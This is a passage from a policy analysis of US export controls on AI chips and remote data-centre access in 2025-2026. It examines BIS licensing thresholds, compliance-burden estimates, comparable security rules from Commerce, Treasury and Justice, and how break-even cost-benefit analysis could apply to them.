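4. If a data centre later starts serving such customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, does not need a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. But BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them, and a customer could combine computing power from several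 unlinked data centres. A low limit makes sense for both reasons, but it also covers many more data centres. An operator that rents 100 H100s to Chinese customers at each of eight linked sites is over the limit.

### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. All five were capped countries under the diffusion rule. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

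For these five countries, the new rule may be stricter than the one it replaced. Under the diffusion rule, a hospital in São Paulo could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it ordered directly from the manufacturer. The November rule appears to have no such exception for small orders, so the hospital's supplier may need a licence to sell it even one server. A large Malaysian operator is better off in one respect, because it no longer competes with other applicants for a share of a fixed national cap.

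The exemption for American companies will probably move business to them. If Microsoft and a local competitor both want 5,000 chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, Microsoft's supplier files a report and ships, while the competitor's supplier applies for a licence and waits. A full analysis would count this shift in business as a transfer and consider whether it raises prices for the competitor's customers.

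### What BIS published about the rule's costs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no figures for filings, costs or savings. We could not establish the rule's filings estimate, its classification under Executive Order 12866 or any savings claimed for the repeal.

Surprisingly, the announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Any estimate of new applications would have to start from licensing records that BIS keeps, so if the rule was written elsewhere in the government, there is some doubt about who made the estimate and what data they used.

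Other recent estimates provide a comparison. In April 2026, BIS postponed a deadline in the foundry rule and told OMB to expect 75 more requests for advisory opinions, taking a total of 38 hours. In November, it ended the special status that had let three chipmakers in China receive certain American goods without individual licences. BIS expected that change, which PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* covers, to lead to about 1,000 more applications a year. The last column of the table applies the same 29.7 minutes to every filing.

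| Action | Change in yearly filings | Hours at 29.7 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 800 more | 396 |
| End of its enforcement, May 2025 | No estimate | None |
| One-year suspension of the ownership rule, November 2025 | 245 fewer | 121 fewer |
| Case-by-case review for China, January 2026 | 100 more | 49.5 |
| Foundry rule deadline, April 2026 | 75 more | 37 |
| End of special status for three chipmakers, November 2026 | 1,000 more | 495 |

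BIS expected more filings from a change affecting three chipmakers than from a worldwide licensing system. The comparison is not quite fair, because a chip factory buys thousands of different tools, parts and chemicals from many suppliers, whereas a data centre can buy most of its chips in a few large orders. The estimate of 800 may also have been a net figure. Even so, it is hard to believe that more than 100 countries would have produced fewer filings than three companies.

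A rough calculation also suggests that the November chip rule, with five countries and one end-use test, could produce about as much paperwork as BIS expected from the entire diffusion framework. Assuming that each country has 40 local buyers and each buyer places three orders a year, there would be 600 licence applications. If 50 data centres apply to keep serving Chinese customers, and exporters to ten American companies file quarterly reports for each country, that adds 50 applications and 200 reports, for a total of 850 filings. All of these inputs are guesses, and the real number of small buyers could easily be several times higher.

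A burden estimate that counted only filings would again leave out most of the work, because BIS expects exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns their customers. A cloud company with 5,000 business customers would spend 10,000 hours on this if each check took two hours.

### Savings from repealing a rule that nobody enforced

Any claim about savings from the repeal depends on the baseline, the situation with which the analyst compares the new rule. The repeal removes a worldwide licence requirement, the security standards for approved operators and caps that might have blocked $500 million to $10 billion of sales a year, if the baseline is the regulations as written. If the baseline is what exporters were doing in November 2026, the repeal removes little beyond the legal uncertainty that followed the GAO decision.

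The 2003 version of Circular A-4, in force again since 2025, defines the baseline as the world as it would be without the new rule. That favours the second baseline, since BIS would presumably have kept ignoring the framework. But the circular also recommends using more than one baseline when each is reasonable and the choice between them makes a large difference. GAO had found that the framework was still in the regulations, and a later administration could have started enforcing it, so the first baseline is arguably reasonable too.

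BIS cannot easily claim that the repeal saved companies much, because its November rule states that the framework "has never been enforced" and companies may never have borne its costs. Against a baseline of no enforcement, every licence for Malaysia or Brazil is a new burden rather than a reduced version of an old one.

The new costs alone might put the rule in the costliest class. At the H100 rental price used earlier, $2.50 an hour, 760 chips bring in about $16.6 million a year. Seven data centres that each lost a tenant of that size would lose about $116 million, though some would find other customers. Many of the owners are foreign, so OIRA has a reason under the 2003 circular to leave out part of this loss. Lost chip sales by American manufacturers would count in full, and losing sales of about 3,300 chips would again be enough to put the rule in that class.

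### Deadlines and early reactions

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that BIS has nine days for its first review and that other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. BIS must decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days in all, but the time an applicant takes to answer questions does not count towards that limit, so an operator that applied on the first day and followed every instruction could still miss the deadline.

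Morrison Foerster expects "major implications for a broad set of industries" and calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data-centre contracts contestable. Operators signed those contracts when BIS's published view was that cloud access needed no licence. The firm suggests that companies comment on the 12 million TPP limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That could be expensive, because a cloud company saves money by moving work to whichever machines are free.

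Johnson's early CyberScoop news report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), presents the rule as a large increase in scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known site Bureaucracy Times, objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five, and that the size of the compliance burden is still an open question. The first objection is fair, because without some estimate of how many chips smugglers move through Brazil, nobody can compare the benefit of licensing every sale there with the cost.

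John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for its security benefits. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it closed a loophole that China had used for years. His statement does not mention costs.

Companies can send BIS their own figures until 19 January 2027. They have better information than they had in 2025, because they know which customers they must now check and which orders need a licence.

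## National security rules of the same years that did weigh costs and benefits

BIS published its AI and chip rules without a cost-benefit analysis, but other security rules of the same period had one, including a rule on cars that BIS issued the day after the diffusion rule. Those other rules addressed much the same concern, that China or another adversary would use American technology, money or data against the United States.

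Four of these rules rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Unlike the DPA and ECRA, IEEPA contains no exemption of its own from rulemaking procedure. This difference doesn't affect the duty to weigh costs and benefits, which comes from Executive Order 12866 and applies equally to significant rules under all three statutes.

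### Cloud customers, January 2024

President Biden's AI order, which led to the 2024 reporting proposal, also directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that combined this with an older instruction to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. It classed the proposal as significant, as BIS did with the reporting proposal eight months later. Unlike the BIS proposal, this one included a regulatory impact analysis of about 16 pages.

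Commerce split the work into seven tasks, such as reading the rule, setting up an identity-checking programme and updating it every year. It calculated the cost of each task by multiplying the number of firms, the share of them that would have to do it, the hours it would take and the hourly wage. Setting up a programme, for example, would take an operations manager 80 hours at $118 an hour, or $9,440 per firm. The wages were national averages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads.

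The estimated total was between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the low and high estimates count different numbers of firms. The low estimate covers 25 cloud providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. At the high estimate's average of about $93,500 per firm, 25 providers would spend a total of $2.3 million a year.

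Commerce published its inputs, so readers can also check its low estimate, which is probably too low. It assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, at about $39 each. But Commerce also wrote that four large providers dominate the market, and those companies could have far more than 1,000 new foreign customers a year. A provider with 500,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend about $19.5 million on checks, unless it automated them.

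The analysis also contains an arithmetic error. Commerce estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, assuming that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs give $1,023,000. Readers cannot check BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours for this kind of error because BIS did not publish its inputs.

Commerce allowed 20 minutes for a report on a foreign customer's AI training run, compared with the 83 hours that BIS's total implies for each quarterly report from a developer. The cloud company would have reported little more than the customer's identity, contact and payment details, and the existence of the training run. Even so, 20 minutes looks optimistic, because the company would first have to work out whether a customer's job met the technical conditions. Elsewhere in its analysis, Commerce allowed each affected firm 28 to 80 hours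 a year to handle reports on foreign customers and resellers.

Commerce wrote that it lacked the data to put a precise dollar value on the rule's benefits. It described them in words instead, writing that cyberattacks were growing more frequent and that their costs were "undoubtedly high".

### Investment in Chinese technology, November 2024

The Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It bans some deals and requires investors to notify Treasury of others.

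Treasury claimed the foreign affairs exemption in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, so in its view the act did not require it to take comments. It took them anyway because the president's order on outbound investment required it. OIRA reviewed the rule as significant, and Treasury weighed costs and benefits at length, although its highest cost estimate was less than 5 percent of the $200 million threshold for a full analysis. An agency can therefore claim a security exemption from one requirement and still do the analysis covered by another.

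Treasury started from a commercial database, which showed 180 American investors making 318 relevant deals in China over about three years, an average of 60 investors and 106 deals a year. It tripled both averages to allow for deals that the database missed. It then assumed that each deal would take 10 hours to understand the rule, up to 40 to run extra checks on the Chinese company, and 50 to prepare a notification. At 100 hours each, 318 deals a year would take 31,800 hours.

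Treasury valued an hour of work at $221 to $290, basing the low figure on tripled national wages and the high one on Washington lawyers' billing rates. It estimated the yearly cost at $4.2 million to $9.2 million, assuming no extra checks for the low figure. These hourly rates are four to six times the $51.18 that BIS used for its industry surveys, and close to the $250 assumed earlier for work on the AI reports.

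Because Treasury published its calculation, commenters could challenge it. One argued that the true cost was at least ten times Treasury's original estimate of $2.8 million to $6.1 million. Others objected that the estimate left out the cost of checking deals that turn out not to be covered, and of deals that investors would abandon because of the rule. Treasury rejected the tenfold figure because the commenter gave no data for it, but raised its count of deals by half, from 212 to 318.

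Treasury would not estimate the profits that investors lose when they give up a deal, calling any figure speculative. It also wrote that protecting national security "is difficult to quantify", but it expected benefits that, "while qualitative, will outweigh the compliance costs".

### Personal data and connected cars, January 2025

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) appeared on 8 January 2025, a week before the diffusion rule. It bans or restricts transactions that could give China and other named countries large amounts of Americans' personal data. According to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Justice* (2025), Justice estimated the cost at about $459 million a year. Justice expected substantial benefits but said they were difficult to quantify. They included stopping foreign governments from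 singling out individual Americans and from using the data to help develop biological weapons.

The closest comparison is another BIS rule. In September 2024, fifteen days after it published the reporting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed to ban certain Chinese and Russian equipment and software from cars that connect to the internet, and posted a separate regulatory impact analysis online with the proposal. The final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), appeared on 16 January 2025.

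According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), BIS estimated that the car rule would cost between $160 million and $250 million a year. BIS described the benefits as better protection from foreign adversaries and a lower chance of a catastrophic attack through remotely controlled cars. It also acknowledged that the rule could disrupt supply chains and make American carmakers less competitive abroad, without estimating the dollar value of either cost. Critics of the diffusion rule wanted BIS to examine the same kind of loss of competitiveness for chip makers.

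BIS asked for public comment on connected cars in March 2024 and finished the rule ten and a half months later. According to the White House, the diffusion rule followed ten months of talks. The two periods were similar, so time does not explain the difference between BIS's two January rules.

| Rule | Legal basis | Class under Executive Order 12866 | Firms | Cost per year | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
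| Cloud customers, proposed January 2024 | IEEPA; Executive Orders 13984 and 14110 | Significant | 25 to 1,837 | $270,672 to $171.7 million | In words |
| Outbound investment, November 2024 | IEEPA; Executive Order 14105 | Significant | 180 | $4.2 million to $9.2 million | In words; expected to exceed costs |
| Bulk data, January 2025 | IEEPA; Executive Order 14117 | Significant (also "major" under the Congressional Review Act) | No figure in GAO's report | $459 million | In words; expected to be substantial |
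| Connected cars, January 2025 | IEEPA; Executive Order 13873 | Significant (also "major") | No figure in GAO's report | $160 million to $250 million | In words |

These four rules show that a security purpose doesn't rule out a published analysis, and that agencies sometimes publish one even when the expected cost is far below the threshold that requires it. They don't show how often this happens, because four rules that all have analyses are not a random sample of security rules.

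These rules also don't show that a cost-benefit analysis would have settled the argument over the diffusion rule. Commerce and Treasury mostly counted staff time in the cloud and investment rules. Commerce did not estimate how many foreign customers would leave American cloud companies, and Treasury declined to estimate the cost of lost deals. If BIS had used either method for chips, it would have estimated compliance work much better but still left out lost sales, which were probably the largest cost.

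The agencies also gave different reasons for not applying the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. Justice relied on the act's security exclusion, reasoning that every provision of its rule addressed a national emergency. BIS concluded that the car rule fell below the act's cost threshold, which had risen with inflation to somewhat under $190 million. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with BIS's highest cost estimate, which was above the threshold, unless much of the cost was something other than spending by companies.

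### A check on Treasury's estimate, October 2026

Congress put the outbound investment programme into statute in December 2025 by adding Title VIII to the DPA. In October 2026 Treasury proposed regulations under that title, with comments due by 7 December. Like the 2024 reporting proposal, the new programme falls under the DPA and requires companies to report on advanced technology.

The Department of the Treasury's notice *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. That is less than a fifth of the 318 a year estimated in the 2024 analysis, and about half of the database's yearly average, which Treasury had tripled to get that estimate.

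Treasury had presented the 318 as an upper limit, assuming that every deal investors looked into would need a notification. The count does not support the commenter's view that the cost was ten times higher. It leaves the other complaints open, however, because it excludes deals that investors abandoned or checked and found exempt. Some investors may also have failed to report deals, and Treasury has been watching for this.

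Even so, BIS's estimates for AI and chips were never checked against actual filings. BIS did not enforce the diffusion rule and never finalized the reporting proposal, so neither produced any. A later count would also have been hard to compare with the diffusion rule's estimate of 800 submissions, because BIS did not divide that total by type of filing.

### How break-even analysis works

All four agencies stopped at the same point, with costs in dollars and benefits in words. The break-even method in Circular A-4 goes one step further without pricing the benefits. For a rule meant to prevent one kind of event, the calculation is:

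required cut in the yearly chance of an event = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss if the event happens

Justice's rule costs $459 million a year. If a data theft would cost the country $10 billion, the rule pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that theft by 4.6 percentage points, which is the same as preventing one such theft about every 22 years. Treasury's rule, at $9.2 million a year, has to prevent one about every 1,090 years.

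The Transportation Security Administration has used this method for aviation rules, including its 2016 rule on body scanners at airports. The agency describes several possible attacks, puts a dollar value on the deaths and destruction in each, and calculates how often the rule would have to prevent one to justify its cost. It does not have to estimate the likelihood of an attack, which is usually the number it knows least about.

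Neither Commerce in its cloud proposal nor Treasury in its investment rule calculated a break-even figure. Treasury had already put the cost at $9.2 million a year, and needed only a plausible size for the loss the rule was meant to prevent. When it said the benefits would outweigh the costs, it was judging them to be worth more than that amount. A break-even figure would have let readers judge whether that was reasonable.

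### The reporting proposal as a worked example

At the wage BIS used for its surveys, the 5,000 hours in the reporting proposal cost $255,900 a year. If an AI-assisted attack would cost $10 billion, the reports would have to lower the yearly chance of it by about one in 39,000 to break even. For a $1 billion attack, the reduction would have to be about one in 3,900.

How easily the reports could cut the probability of an attack by one in 39,000 depends on how likely the attack was to begin with, since a rule can't remove more risk than there is. The table shows what share of the existing risk the reports would have to remove.

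| Yearly chance of a $10 billion attack without the reports | Share of that risk the reports must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | More than all of it |

The proposal is clearly worth its cost in the first row, but in the last row preventing this kind of attack can't cover that cost. Nobody had a reliable estimate in 2024 of which row was right, and break-even analysis doesn't provide one, so the result can't show that the proposal was worth its cost.

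The share of risk that reports could remove is also uncertain. A report has to reveal the danger in time, someone has to act on it, and the action has to work. If the chances of those steps are, for example, 10, 50 and 20 percent, the reports remove 1 percent of the risk. They then break even only if the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack without them is at least one in 391.

The more important question was which row of the table applies. Trade associations spent a good deal of effort on whether 5,000 hours was too low, but tripling that figure would only triple the percentages, and the first two rows would still look achievable. Using Treasury's wages would multiply the percentages by four to six. Moving from one row to the next changes them tenfold, and experts could easily disagree by several rows.

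The risk of a leak matters more than the paperwork. If the chance of a $10 billion theft of the reported information was even one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss was $1 million a year, about four times the estimated cost of the paperwork hours. With that loss included, the reports would have to remove nearly 13 percent of the risk in the table's second row, instead of the 2.6 percent required when only the paperwork is counted.

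The method can also compare versions of a rule, which is often more useful than judging the whole rule. In the earlier example, where later reports contain only changes, quarterly reporting takes each company 117 more hours a year than annual reporting, or about $90,000 a year for 15 companies. Quarterly reports are worth the extra cost if they lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by at least one in 111,000 more than annual reports would. BIS could have argued for quarterly reports with evidence on how quickly developers start and finish large training runs, without knowing the total risk.

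### Whether security benefits can be quantified

Agencies have real reasons for keeping benefits in words. One is that a published estimate of a threat can give away classified intelligence.

Break-even analysis avoids much of this problem. An agency can publish a rule's cost and the benefit needed to cover it, while keeping its estimate of the threat secret. Officials at OIRA and members of the congressional intelligence committees could privately check that estimate against the benefit needed. The public would have to trust them, which is unsatisfying, but it already has to trust an agency that publishes nothing. With a break-even figure, it would at least know how large a benefit the agency was claiming the rule would meet or exceed.

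A more serious difficulty is that adversaries, unlike floods, adapt to defenses. President Trump's 2021 order behind the cloud proposal warned that foreign hackers move to "replacement infrastructure" before American investigators can catch up with them. If those hackers had responded to the new identity checks by renting computers from a foreign company, the rule would have cost American cloud providers money and prevented little.

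An analyst can allow for this by counting only the risk that the rule eliminates. If half the data thefts that Justice's rule blocks happen anyway by another route, the rule must block thefts worth 9.2 percentage points of yearly risk, instead of 4.6, to repay its cost. The one-half figure is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that nobody adapts. The other route may also be slower or easier to detect, in which case the rule has a benefit even when the adversary gets around it.

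Adaptation weakens any estimate over time, so an agency should revisit it. For Treasury's investment rule, the president's order told Treasury to consider, within a year of the effective date and periodically afterwards, whether to amend the rule. The rule's notifications give Treasury some of the data it needs to do so.

Other countries' decisions can change both the costs and the benefits of a rule. Treasury accepted that foreign investors, including some from countries that are not American allies, might replace the Americans it kept out of Chinese companies. The Americans would then lose the profits, and the Chinese companies would still get the money. They might not get the advice and business contacts that American investors bring, which were a large part of the president's concern. If allies passed similar rules, the American restriction would be more effective and would put American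 investors at less of a disadvantage. Treasury said it was trying to persuade allies to pass such rules, and it left room to exempt some deals in countries that adopted them.

Treasury gave this uncertainty as a reason not to estimate indirect costs. But an agency that cannot predict whether allies will follow can still publish an estimate for each case. That approach would have suited the diffusion rule particularly well. The rule would have cost more and achieved less if Chinese suppliers could fill the orders American companies lost than if they could not. BIS would have had to say how many AI chips it thought China could export by 2027, the question its critics and supporters most needed to settle.

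A last objection is that people remember a number and forget the doubts attached to it. Someone could quote Commerce's $171.7 million as the cost of checking cloud customers without mentioning that it depends on counting every telecommunications reseller in the country. But withholding the analysis does not remove this risk. People could also quote BIS's 5,000 hours and 800 submissions out of context, and BIS gave readers no calculation they could use to correct those figures.
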